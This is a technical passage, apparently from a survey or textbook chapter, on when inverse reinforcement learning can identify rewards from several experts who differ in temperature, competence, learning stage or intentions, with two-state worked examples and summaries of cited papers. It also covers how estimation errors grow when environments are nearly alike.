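Suppose two experts in the two-state world each earn 1 per step in state 1, with a discount factor of 0.5. The careless expert has a temperature of 1 and, from either state, chooses state 1 in 62 percent of steps. The careful expert has a temperature of 0.1 and does so in 99 percent. An observer pools equally long records of the two, treating them as one expert. The careful expert is almost never in state 2, so nearly all the choices recorded there are the careless expert's. The pooled expert therefore seems to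 choose state 1 in 85 percent of steps from state 1 but only 63 percent of steps from state 2. A soft-optimal expert whose reward depends only on the state would choose state 1 equally often from both, so the observer would wrongly conclude that the reward depends on the action.

Keeping the experts' records separate avoids this error but doesn't remove the ambiguity due to shaping. Shaping leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged at every temperature, so observing experts who differ only in temperature leaves as many free parameters in the reward as observing a single expert. The observer still needs a second environment or discount factor.

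### Two unknown temperatures

The linear system of Rolland and colleagues for two environments assumes one shared temperature. If each expert has its own unknown temperature, equating the two reward formulas gives

$$\lambda_1 \log \pi^1(a|s) - \lambda_2 \log \pi^2(a|s) + \Big[v^1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T^1(s'|s,a)\,v^1(s')\Big] - \Big[v^2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T^2(s'|s,a)\,v^2(s')\Big] = 0.$$

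This is linear in its $2|S|+2$ unknowns, the two value functions and the two temperatures. It always has at least two independent solutions. One has zero temperatures and constant values, $1/(1-\gamma_1)$ and $1/(1-\gamma_2)$, and corresponds to adding 1 to every reward. The other is the true temperatures and value functions.

If the solution space has only these two dimensions, every solution is $k$ times the true solution plus $c$ times the constant solution. Temperatures are positive, so $k$ is positive. The reward formula is linear in the unknowns, so the inferred reward is $k$ times the true reward plus $c$. The observer has therefore identified the reward up to scale and shift.

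The two environments must therefore still pass the rank test, because any extra solution with zero temperatures would add a dimension. Also, no reward can explain expert 1's policy while leaving expert 2 indifferent among all its actions. If one did, the observer could add any amount of it to the true reward and raise expert 1's temperature to match.

The pair of environments that illustrated the rank test earlier fails this second condition. The discount factor is 0.9, and "switch" fails half the time from either state in environment 2. Each expert chooses state 1 with the same probability in both states, so its choices in the second state are partly redundant with those in the first. As a result, for every pair of temperatures, some reward fits both experts' behavior.

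Now suppose that "switch" in environment 2 fails half the time from state 2 but always succeeds from state 1. Expert 1 has a temperature of 1 and expert 2 a temperature of 0.5, but the observer knows neither. Expert 1's log odds are 0.9 for staying in state 1 and 0.9 for trying to leave state 2. Expert 2's are 3.02 and 1.51. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the amounts by which the experts value state 1 above state 2. The reward for staying in state 1 minus that for leaving it is

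$$0.9\lambda_1 - 0.9g_1 = 3.02\lambda_2 - 0.9g_2,$$

and the reward for leaving state 2 minus that for staying there is

$$0.9\lambda_1 - 0.9g_1 = 1.51\lambda_2 - 0.45g_2.$$

The left sides are equal, but the first right side is twice the second, so both sides of both equations are zero. Therefore staying and leaving earn the same in each state, $g_1=\lambda_1$, and $g_2=3.36\lambda_2$. The reward for staying in state 1 minus that for staying in state 2 is $\lambda_1$ according to expert 1's policy and $1.66\lambda_2+0.1g_2=2\lambda_2$ according to expert 2's. So expert 1's temperature is twice expert 2's, and the reward gap between the states equals expert 1's temperature. An observer who knew one temperature could calculate the other and the scale of the reward.

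With two states and two actions, the system has only four equations for six unknowns. Unless the fitted temperatures have opposite signs, the observer can't tell from these equations whether the experts share a reward.

### Records without names

An observer may not know which of many records come from equally careful experts. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, model each record as coming from a soft-optimal expert with one of a few rewards and one of a few temperatures. They prove that if every state can be reached from every other, the distribution of long enough records determines the rewards, the temperatures and how common each combination is. For one reward and two temperatures in the two-state world, records of seven decisions are enough.

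The theorem covers a single known environment, so it can resolve the ambiguity from shaping only by convention. Zhu and colleagues require the rewards in each state to average zero over the actions, and they fix the reward's overall size. For the careful and careless experts above, with equal weights on all states and actions, their method would give a reward of 1 for choosing state 1 and −1 for choosing state 2, with temperatures of 0.4 and 4. The ratio of the temperatures is right, but this reward, like the rival reward $\log\pi$, gives wrong forecasts at other discount factors.

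Zhu and colleagues applied the method to 140 autumn migration records from 79 white storks. A model with four rewards and three temperatures scored better than models with a single temperature on a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Birds assigned higher temperatures flew in more variable directions and were farther ahead on the route. Zhu and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that the birds in front search for rising air, which the followers then use. If that is the explanation, some of the variation modeled as randomness is purposeful searching.

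### Experts known to fall short

A person can also choose badly in ways that no temperature describes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes no rule for how the weaker experts choose. The observer watches one optimal expert and several others. For each other expert $i$, the observer knows a bound $\xi_i$ on how much less total reward that expert collects than the optimal one, starting from any state.

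Let $\zeta(s,a)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then doing as the optimal expert does. It is zero for the optimal expert's own actions. Every feasible reward is a shaping term minus $\zeta$, and each weaker expert adds the constraint

$$\sum_{s} d^{\,i}_{s_0}(s) \sum_a \pi_i(a|s)\,\zeta(s,a) \;\leq\; \xi_i \quad\text{for every starting state } s_0,$$

where $d^{\,i}_{s_0}(s)$ is the discounted number of visits that expert $i$ makes to state $s$. The left side adds up the small losses along the expert's path, and the total can't exceed the bound.

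In the two-state world with a discount factor of 0.5, an apprentice that always stays where it is makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits to state 2 when it starts there, so $2\,\zeta(2,\text{stay})\leq\xi$. If the reward depends only on the state, $\zeta(2,\text{stay})$ is half the reward gap between the states, so the gap is at most $\xi$. The optimal expert's behavior shows only that the gap isn't negative.

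The most informative weaker expert acts very differently from the optimal one yet loses little. A weaker expert who copies the optimal one adds no information. Neither does a bound on the loss of $1/(1-\gamma)$ or more, because the paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1. The constraints apply only to actions that a weaker expert takes and the optimal one doesn't. They put no direct limit on the shaping term, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them. A known minimum loss would rule out the zero reward, but the model specifies only maximum losses.

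The harder problem is obtaining the bounds. Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing team that watches professionals, test drivers and beginners. If lap time were all that mattered, the team could measure each driver's loss, but then it would already know the reward. If the drivers also care about tire wear and safety, the team has to estimate each driver's loss in units of a reward it doesn't know.

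Weaker experts can also require more data. Poiani and colleagues let the observer try any action in any state and see the next state along with one choice from each expert. They prove a lower bound on the number of trials needed to estimate the feasible set to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. The bound is the larger of the cost with one expert, which is of order

$$\frac{|S||A|}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta}+|S|\Big),$$

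and an extra term of order

$$\frac{q^2|S|\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,\pi_{\min}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the weaker experts play their actions, and $q$ is the largest $\xi_i$ divided by $\pi_{\min}$. This bound requires $q$ to be below 1. Sampling every state and action equally often matches the lower bound, up to logarithms, when $q$ is at most 1. The extra term can be large in theory, but with 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\delta = 0.05$, it dominates only when $\pi_{\min}$ is below about 1 in 14,000, ignoring constants.

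### Experts who are still learning

A beginner's policy changes with practice, and the changes contain information about the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert would avoid. Jacq and colleagues introduced this setting in 2019 and assumed that the learner's policy keeps improving. Ramponi and colleagues assume instead that each update follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the policy raises total reward fastest.

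Let $\theta_t$ be the numbers that describe the learner's policy after $t$ updates, $\alpha_t$ the learning rate, and $w$ the unknown weights on known features of the reward. Then

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \alpha_t\, G_t\, w,$$

where $G_t$ contains the derivatives of each feature's discounted total with respect to the policy. The equation is linear in $w$, so an observer who knows everything else can find the weights by least squares, as long as no change in the weights leaves every update the same.

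Suppose a learner in the two-state world starts by choosing at random, and $\theta$ is its log odds of choosing state 1 from either state. At a discount factor of 0.5, its total reward is a constant plus $pD$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing state 1 and $D$ is the reward gap. The derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $D\,p(1-p)$, which is $D/4$ at the start. With a learning rate of 1, one update raises $p$ to 56 percent if $D=1$ and to 73 percent if $D=4$. An optimal expert would act the same in both cases. But an observer who doesn't know the learning rate can infer only the product of the rate and $D$ from the update.

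Watching someone learn doesn't remove the ambiguity from shaping either, because shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and so leaves the gradient unchanged at every stage. A learner who earns 0.5 for each action that leads to state 1, and nothing for being in that state, would go through the same policies as the learner with $D=1$. Either the features have to exclude such alternatives, or the observer has to watch the learner in another environment.

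When the observer has only recorded runs, Ramponi and colleagues first estimate the policy at each stage, then alternate between estimating the learning rates and the weights. Their error bound for estimated gradients has one part that shrinks as the observer sees more updates and another that shrinks only with more runs per policy. In their 2020 gridworld experiments, they normalized the weights before comparing them, and the method recovered them for four learning algorithms, including some that don't explicitly follow the gradient. The earlier method of Jacq and colleagues failed on one of the four.

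### When any rule is possible

Soft-optimality, bounded loss and gradient learning all restrict how a reward can lead to behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such a restriction. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy.

Every reward then fits every policy, because one possible planner returns the observed policy whatever reward it is given. A natural reply is that such a planner is contrived and that the observer should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they find that three absurd explanations are about as short as any:

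- The planner ignores the reward, which is zero everywhere, and returns the observed policy.
- The planner maximizes the immediate reward, which is 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other.
- The planner minimizes the immediate reward, which is −1 for the observed action and 0 for any other.

They reason that any correct explanation can generate the policy, and building one of these three from the policy takes only a few more instructions. They also reverse the true explanation. If a planner $p$ with reward $R$ produces the behavior, so does a planner that flips the sign of its reward and then applies $p$, when given $-R$. The flip adds almost nothing to the program's length, so choosing the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

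Every reward trivially fits with some planner, and the reversal needs only a language in which flipping a sign adds little length. But the claim that the explanation we would find reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported by the many details of human biases and by how much people disagree about what is rational.

### Whether varying the environment helps

Armstrong and Mindermann's formal analysis covers one environment, and they say that watching the agent in many tasks does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. Each of their explanations can be checked against a second environment with the same reward.

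The second environment rules out the planner that maximizes immediate reward. When "stay" and "switch" swap effects, an optimal expert in state 1 changes its action, but this planner would repeat the old one. The planner that minimizes immediate reward fails for the same reason. The planner that ignores its reward still fits the behavior. Its program can contain the true planner and the true reward, run them on any environment, and disregard the reward it was given. It therefore doesn't need to list a policy for each environment, and it is a few instructions longer than the true explanation however many environments the observer adds.

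Reversing both the reward and the experts' preference for better actions leaves their behavior unchanged in every environment, so the reversed explanation also remains possible. It already appeared in the linear system for unknown temperatures, where multiplying a solution by −1 reverses the reward and makes both temperatures negative. Negative temperatures describe experts who take worse actions more often. The observer excluded that solution by assuming that temperatures are positive.

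Known task rewards, as in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, can rule out some ways of choosing but not others. If a driver parks when the known reward for parking rises, that doesn't fit a planner that minimizes the sum of known and unknown rewards, but it does fit one that seeks the known reward and avoids the unknown one. To rule out the second planner, the observer has to assume that the driver treats both rewards alike.

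Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a poker player, Alice, who calls with a hand that only four tens can beat. She may want the money and think Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confident play that he has the four tens. They agree that watching her play when she can see Bob's cards would in practice settle the question, but point out that this already assumes Alice uses what she knows to get what she wants. They call such assumptions normative and conclude that observers need some, though perhaps only weak ones.

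### Learning the rule from many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well rewards can be inferred under weak assumptions. In their experiments each task has its own reward and the planner stays the same, which is the opposite of the usual arrangement. They note that sharing a planner doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, so they also assume either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

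The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. When the rewards for some tasks are known, the method first trains the planner on those tasks and then infers the other rewards. When no rewards are known, it first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

The tests used 8,000 policies in random 14-by-14 grids for each of 12 simulated people. Six were optimal, too confident, too cautious, short-sighted, or hyperbolic discounters of the naive and sophisticated kinds, and the other six were noisy versions of these. This table gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred one, as a percentage of the maximum:

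| Method | Average of all 12 | Optimal person | Optimal person with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Planner learned from a random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planning, assuming near-optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

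Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. But when the person was optimal, the exact method earned 98 percent and the learned planners earned 87 to 89 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and they recommend a middle ground between learned planners and known biases. Networks have improved since 2019, but even with more accurate planning, the second assumption would still be needed.

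The random start yielded almost worthless rewards, but it predicted people's actions best when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same. For the optimal person, it predicted 72 percent of actions correctly, compared with 64 percent from the near-optimal start. An observer who judged the methods by their forecasts in new environments would therefore have picked the one that yielded the worst rewards.

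A known bias can make a reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby, so an observer learns nothing about them from the choice. An optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger. The observer must know about the optimism, though, because a rational person would take the same risk only if the reward were large enough to justify it.

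## Experts whose rewards only partly agree

Experts who choose by the same rule may still have different rewards. Suppose that in the two-state world, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, one expert earns 1 per step in state 1 and another earns 1 per step in state 2. Each spends 99 percent of its time in the state it prefers. An observer who pools equally long records of the two sees what looks like one expert that stays put 98.7 percent of the time in either state. The simplest reward that fits gives 0.43 more for staying than for moving and doesn't favor either state. Neither expert has this reward. The first expert, if placed in state 2, would almost always leave at once.

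Disagreement between experts' rewards is easy to spot when the observer knows which expert produced each record. In one environment, a reward and a temperature determine exactly one soft-optimal policy, so experts who share both must follow the same policy. Comparing experts from different environments is harder, because their policies would differ even if their rewards were the same.

### Testing for a shared reward

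The linear system for two environments usually has no solution if the experts have different rewards. In one example, the discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. The first expert, who prefers state 1, acts in an environment where "switch" always works. The second, who prefers state 2, acts in an environment where "switch" always works from state 1 but fails half the time from state 2. The first expert stays in state 1 with probability 0.71 and leaves state 2 with the same probability. The second stays in state 1 with probability 0.26 and tries to leave state 2 with probability 0.37.

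Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the amounts by which the experts value state 1 above state 2. A shared reward for staying in state 1 minus that for leaving it requires

$$0.9 - 0.9g_1 = -1.05 - 0.9g_2,$$

and a shared reward for leaving state 2 minus that for staying there requires

$$0.9 - 0.9g_1 = -0.52 - 0.45g_2.$$

The first right side is twice the second and both equal the same left side, so all three are zero, which gives $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = -1.16$. The first expert's policy then implies that the reward for staying in state 1 minus the reward for staying in state 2 is 1, and the second's implies that it is −1, so no reward satisfies both.

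But the test's result depends on the environments. If "switch" fails half the time from both states in the second environment, the same two experts pass. The reward that fits both gives 3 for staying in state 1, 21 for leaving it, 0 for staying in state 2 and −18 for leaving it. The test has little power here because the two-state world has only one condition to violate, which these two policies happen to satisfy. The earlier example with 18 states and 5 actions had 55 conditions.

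Unequal temperatures or an observer's mistake about the transitions can leave the system without a solution even when the experts share a reward, so a failed test doesn't show that they disagree. If they do disagree, it doesn't show what they disagree about. An observer who is confident in the rest of the model can replace the assumption of a shared reward with a weaker one, such as that the experts fall into a few groups with one reward each, that they share part of their reward, or that their rewards are all mixtures of a few common ones.

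### Sorting experts into groups

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) introduced an algorithm for records that aren't labeled by purpose, such as the trips of a driver who heads calmly to the store one day and rushes to a meeting the next. The algorithm assumes that each record follows one of $K$ rewards, each a weighted sum of known features. It uses its current estimates of the rewards to compute the probability that each record follows each one. It then refits each reward to all the records, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps.

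The two-state world, with a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, illustrates the first step. Each choice of state 1 multiplies by $e^{0.5}$ the odds that the record came from the expert who prefers state 1, and each choice of state 2 divides those odds by the same number. Starting from even odds, a record with six choices of state 1 and four of state 2 gives a 73 percent probability that it came from that expert. With 62 choices of state 1 and 38 of state 2, the odds are about 160,000 to 1 in that expert's favor.

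In their first test of the grouping, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used 12 paths through a 5-by-5 grid with puddles. Five came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The researchers allowed five groups, and the algorithm found two distinct policies plus three copies. It assigned the clear cases correctly and gave one ambiguous path a 0.3 probability of coming from the puddle avoider.

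The second test used a simulated highway, where a person imitated four kinds of driver, including one who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road and one who hit every car. The learner then had to drive well according to the reward behind a new record. It did much better when it grouped the earlier records than when it treated them all as one expert's, and grouping also beat learning from the new record alone. If the learner can't tell which group a new record belongs to, it averages the groups' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and plans for the average. As in the regret rule for choosing environments, this is the best choice under uncertainty, even though the average may also match no expert's reward.

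The algorithm performs well in these experiments, but the paper doesn't prove that it identifies the groups or their rewards. For soft-optimal experts, the theorem by Zhu and colleagues on unlabeled records fills part of this gap, but only with a convention that fixes the shaping. If every record comes from one environment, each group's reward still has one free number per state. The observer can apply the rank test to a group only if its members act in different environments, and then needs another way to tell who belongs to the group. Otherwise, the two opposed experts in the last example could end up in the same group.

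Fit alone doesn't determine the number of groups either, because giving every expert a separate group always fits. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) infers the number from the data and a prior that allows any number of groups but favors few. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also infers the number from the data and a prior. Its neural network computes features that all groups share, and a separate part of the network for each group turns these features into that group's reward.

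### Real experts and changing minds

Many grouping methods simulate the environment or plan again for every candidate reward. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) avoid both in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*. An optimal expert can't gain by changing its policy slightly, so the gradient of its total reward is zero. That gradient is linear in the weights on known features. The observer can estimate each feature's gradient from recorded runs, look for weights that make the weighted sum as close to zero as the noise allows, and group experts for whom the same weights work. All-zero weights always work, so the method fixes the size of the weights by convention. Weights that combine the features into a shaping term also give a zero gradient, however many experts the group contains.

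The same team applied this approach to people. In *Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2020) studied the operation of the dam on Lake Como in Italy, where the operator's aims changed over the decades as outside conditions changed. They extended the method to an expert whose reward can differ between periods by treating each period as a separate expert. *Dealing with Multiple Experts and Non-Stationarity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Likmeta and colleagues, 2021) adds two applications with several experts, drivers on a highway and Twitter users deciding what to repost. In all three cases the researchers had only fixed records and couldn't experiment. They could judge whether the inferred weights made sense, but they couldn't confirm that the method had found the true rewards, because nobody knows what those are.

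An expert may also change aims within a single record. If the aim could change freely at every step, two rewards, one favoring each state, would explain any sequence of moves in the two-state world. Methods that allow such changes therefore have to restrict them. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) assumes that the chance of switching to another reward depends only on the current reward. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) instead learns a function, such as a recurrent neural network, that predicts the current reward from what the expert has observed. All the rewards still apply in the same environment, so each keeps its own shaping ambiguity.

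### A common part and an individual part

People in one society may agree on most things and differ in detail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) models this with shared reward weights $w^\star$ on known features. Expert $i$ acts optimally for the weights $w^\star + \eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is random noise. The aim is to find a policy that does well under $w^\star$.

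The best policy for the common part of the experts' rewards may be one that few experts follow. Suppose each expert chooses once among three actions with two features. Action A scores (1, 1), B scores (2, −0.5) and C scores (−0.5, 2). With the common weights (1, 1), A is worth 2 and the others 1.5. But an expert with weights (1.5, 0.5) values B at 2.75 and A at 2, and an expert with weights (0.5, 1.5) prefers C. If experts' weights vary enough around the common weights, most experts choose B or C.

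Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the best policy under the common reward can be impossible to identify, even with infinitely many experts and perfect knowledge of each one's policy. In their example, two different common rewards each lead a third of the experts to choose each of three actions, but the best action differs between the two. As a result, no algorithm can guarantee more than the average expert achieves under the common reward. Methods that match the experts' average feature totals come close to that level. The average expert falls short of the best policy by an amount that grows with the noise and, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of features.

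The optimal policy is sometimes identifiable. For a single state with normally distributed noise, Noothigattu and colleagues can find it by looking for the common weights that predict the observed split among the actions. They can also check whether other weights predict the same split but favor a different action. In 2021 they tested this method on 500 simulated experts, using the three actions above and various values in place of −0.5. When that value was between about −1 and 0, the most common action was usually wrong, but the method found the right one almost every time, except when the value was very close to zero and hardly any experts chose A.

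Part of the difficulty is that an optimal expert's behavior doesn't reveal how strongly it prefers its choice. The behavior of soft-optimal experts does if their temperature is known, and observing each of them in environments that pass the rank test identifies every expert's reward up to a constant. But it doesn't identify how the rewards split into common and individual parts. Suppose three experts value state 1 above state 2 by 3, 1 and −1. The common part could be 1, with individual parts 2, 0 and −2, or it could be 0, with individual parts 3, 1 and −1. Observing more environments doesn't help, because adding any function to the common part and subtracting it from every individual part leaves all the rewards unchanged. The observer has to assume something about the individual parts, such as that they average to zero. Repeated inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem because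 the observer knows the part of the reward that changes from task to task.

The individual parts are even less certain in a single environment. Each expert has its own unknown value function, so the observer knows the difference between two experts' rewards only up to shaping. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) puts a prior on how the experts' rewards are related, so that the records of some experts inform the estimates for others. When several rewards lead to the same behavior, the choice between them still depends on the prior.

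### Mixtures of a few common rewards

Commuters may differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding without falling into neat groups. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study $N$ soft-optimal experts with temperature 1 who act in the same environment with different rewards. They aim to predict how each expert would act if the environment changed, for example if a train line closed. Few commuters have visited every part of the network, so the observer would like to use other commuters' behavior to fill the gaps in each commuter's own.

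Tran and colleagues assume that the experts' policies, rather than their rewards, have a simple structure. Pick a reference action $a_0$ and write

$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a|s)}{\pi_i(a_0|s)} = \sum_{j=1}^k W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a),$$

with $k$ unknown functions $\phi_j$ that all experts share and $k$ unknown weights $W_{ij}$ for each expert. The assumption concerns choices, which an observer can see, so it is partly testable. The same idea underlies the low-rank restriction on one expert's changing reward, with experts in place of time steps.

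In the two-state world with a discount factor of 0.5, suppose one expert chooses state 1 with probability 0.62 from either state. The observer has seen a second expert only in state 1, where it stays with probability 0.73. Its log odds of choosing state 1 are 1, twice the first expert's. If $k=1$, its log odds must also be twice the first expert's in state 2, so it would move from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.73. An expert that preferred to stay in its current state could behave the same way in state 1, but it would usually stay in state 2, contrary to this prediction.

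The gaps can be filled this way only if the experts who visit each state together cover all $k$ directions in which policies can vary. Ten thousand visits by experts with the same weights give information about only one direction. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting records of the experts who contributed most to one direction in selected states. Errors in that direction grew with the number of deletions, and faster than when they deleted the same number of records without targeting a direction.

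All of this concerns the policies, and even if they were known exactly, the rewards of $N$ experts in one environment would still have $N|S|$ free numbers, one value function per expert. Tran and colleagues remove these with the anchor condition of van der Laan and colleagues, assuming that in each state the average reward under the condition's known policy is the same for every expert. Each expert's policy then determines one reward on its own, so the variety of experts doesn't help at this step. They also prove that the estimated rewards approach the true ones as the amount of data grows.

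Assuming that the rewards are mixtures of $k$ common rewards wouldn't replace the anchor. Adding a shaping term to a common reward changes each mixture only by a shaping term, so at least $k|S|$ numbers stay free. Different sets of common rewards can also produce the same mixtures. A second environment would help more. If the observer could identify the rewards of $k$ experts whose weights span all the mixtures, those rewards could serve as known features for everyone else. The feature test would then show whether a single environment is enough to find the other experts' weights. This follows from the earlier results on features, but the paper doesn't pursue it.

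### Computing many rewards at once

The algorithm first fits the weights and shared functions to all the choices, with a penalty that favors a small dimension $k$. It then converts policies into rewards, which requires solving for a value function. Given the anchor, the reward is linear in the log-probabilities plus a fixed term, so the algorithm solves this problem once per shared function, rather than once per expert, and combines the results.

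This saving relies on a shortcut, which is to leave out the normalizing term in each expert's log-probabilities. The log odds are sums of the shared functions, but the normalizing term is not, and it differs between experts. Suppose an expert in the two-state world earns 0.25 for each action that leads to state 1 and loses 0.25 for each that leads to state 2, so that the rewards in each state average zero. At a discount factor of 0.5, it chooses state 1 with probability 0.62. The exact calculation returns this reward, while the shortcut returns 0.125 and −0.125, under which the expert would choose state 1 with probability 0.56. The theorem covers only the exact version. In 12 comparisons in the paper, the exact version did better in five, the shortcut did better in five, and two showed no clear difference. But these comparisons used correlation with the true reward as the score, which is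 unaffected by errors of scale like the one in this example.

Tran and colleagues tested the shortcut version in three simulated worlds: a grid of four rooms with colored objects, highway driving, and a recommender system whose users tire of topics. Rewards came from four features that the learner never saw, and $k$ was 4. This table gives the correlation between the learned and true rewards in states that an expert never visited but others did, for 128 experts:

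| World and decisions per expert | Shared functions | Each expert alone | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 100 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| Highway, 500 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four rooms, 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Four rooms, 500 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommender, 100 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Recommender, 500 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Groups did as well as mixtures on the highway but much worse in the other two worlds. In a smaller experiment with five or eight experts, fitting one reward to all of them gave correlations of 0.09, 0.15 and 0.00 in the three worlds, even with 10,000 decisions per expert. With 128 experts, the new method was 4 to 13 times as fast as the method that treats each expert separately with the same anchor.

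The only test of forecasts was in the recommender system, where each user saw fewer items on their favorite topic. This pushed users into states they had rarely visited. For each additional 10 percent of time spent in such states, the two methods that treat experts separately lost about 17 percentage points of the best possible return, while the new method had no measurable loss.

Tran and colleagues normalized the true rewards to satisfy the anchor condition before computing the correlations, so a high correlation isn't evidence that the condition holds. The anchor in their experiments requires the rewards in each state to average zero over the actions. Under this anchor, even the exact calculation would give the original two-state expert the rival reward $\log\pi$ plus a constant, which leads to wrong forecasts at other discount factors. Tran and colleagues list relaxing the shared anchor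 and testing on real behavior as future work.

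## Errors from finite data and too little variation

The rank test assumes that the observer knows the experts' policies and the transition probabilities exactly. Estimating them from records introduces small errors, and solving for the value functions can magnify these errors enormously when the environments are nearly alike.

Take the two-state world where "stay" and "switch" always succeed, with a temperature of 1 and discount factors $\gamma_1 = 0.9$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.5$. As before, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the amounts by which the two experts value state 1 above state 2, and both are 1. Subtracting the equations for the two actions in state 1, and then the equations for "stay" in the two states, gives

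$$\gamma_1 g_1 - \gamma_2 g_2 = A, \qquad (1-\gamma_1)g_1 - (1-\gamma_2)g_2 = B.$$

Here $A$ is expert 1's log odds of staying in state 1 minus expert 2's, and

$$B = \log\frac{\pi^2(\text{stay}|1)}{\pi^2(\text{stay}|2)} - \log\frac{\pi^1(\text{stay}|1)}{\pi^1(\text{stay}|2)}.$$

The solution for the first expert is

$$g_1 = \frac{(1-\gamma_2)A - \gamma_2 B}{\gamma_1-\gamma_2}.$$

Suppose the observer believes that expert 1 stays in state 2 with probability 0.292, when the true figure is 0.289. This error of 0.01 in the log probability makes $B$ 0.01 too high and $g_1$ 0.0125 too low. If the second expert's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the same error would make $g_1$ 0.89 too low. The observer would then think that expert 1 values state 1 only 0.11 more than state 2, and so conclude that staying in state 1 earns 0.8 more than leaving it, when the two earn the same. The inferred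 reward would be close to the rival reward $\log\pi$, which corresponds to a value gap of zero.

Adding the equation for "switch" in state 2 doesn't help. If the estimated probabilities of staying and switching add up to one, the least-squares solution of all four equations is off by 0.97.

An observer needs about 25,000 visits to state 2 to reduce the typical error in this log probability to 0.01. The observer would need about 5,000 times as many visits to find $g_1$ as precisely with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 as with 0.9 and 0.5.

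### The condition number

Cao and colleagues trace this sensitivity to the singular values of the linear system, which measure how much its matrix stretches vectors in a set of perpendicular directions. The smallest singular value of the rank test's matrix $M$ is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behavior. The test succeeds exactly when the second-smallest is positive. If that value is positive but tiny, some non-constant change to the value functions barely alters the equations, so a tiny error in the observed probabilities can produce a large change in the solution.

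Cao and colleagues therefore judge a pair of environments by the ratio of the largest singular value to the second-smallest, here called the pair's condition number. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the two singular values are 2.45 and 0.33, so the condition number is 7.5. With 0.9 and 0.89, they are 2.68 and 0.0075, so the condition number is 360.

For two discount factors in one environment, the problem doesn't show up in the narrower matrix of differences between the actions' transition probabilities, because that matrix doesn't contain the discount factors. In the two-state world, its nonzero singular value is 2 for both pairs of discount factors. The errors grow in the later step, where the observer computes $V^1$ from $V^1 - V^2$ and $\gamma_1V^1-\gamma_2V^2$ and divides by $\gamma_1-\gamma_2$.

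### Actions the expert rarely takes

After $n$ visits to a state, the estimated log probability of an action with probability $p$ has a typical error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

Estimating the log-probability of an action with a standard error of 0.01 requires 10,000 visits to the state if the expert takes the action half the time, but about 10 million if the expert takes it once in a thousand visits.

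A soft-optimal expert takes worse actions exponentially less often as its temperature falls. The reward formula multiplies the log probability by the temperature, which offsets only some of the resulting error. In the two-state world with a discount factor of 0.5, estimating $\lambda\log\pi$ for staying in state 2 to within about 0.01 takes about 44,000 decisions in total at a temperature of 1 and about 2.2 million at 0.1. At the lower temperature, the expert is rarely in state 2 and rarely stays when it is there.

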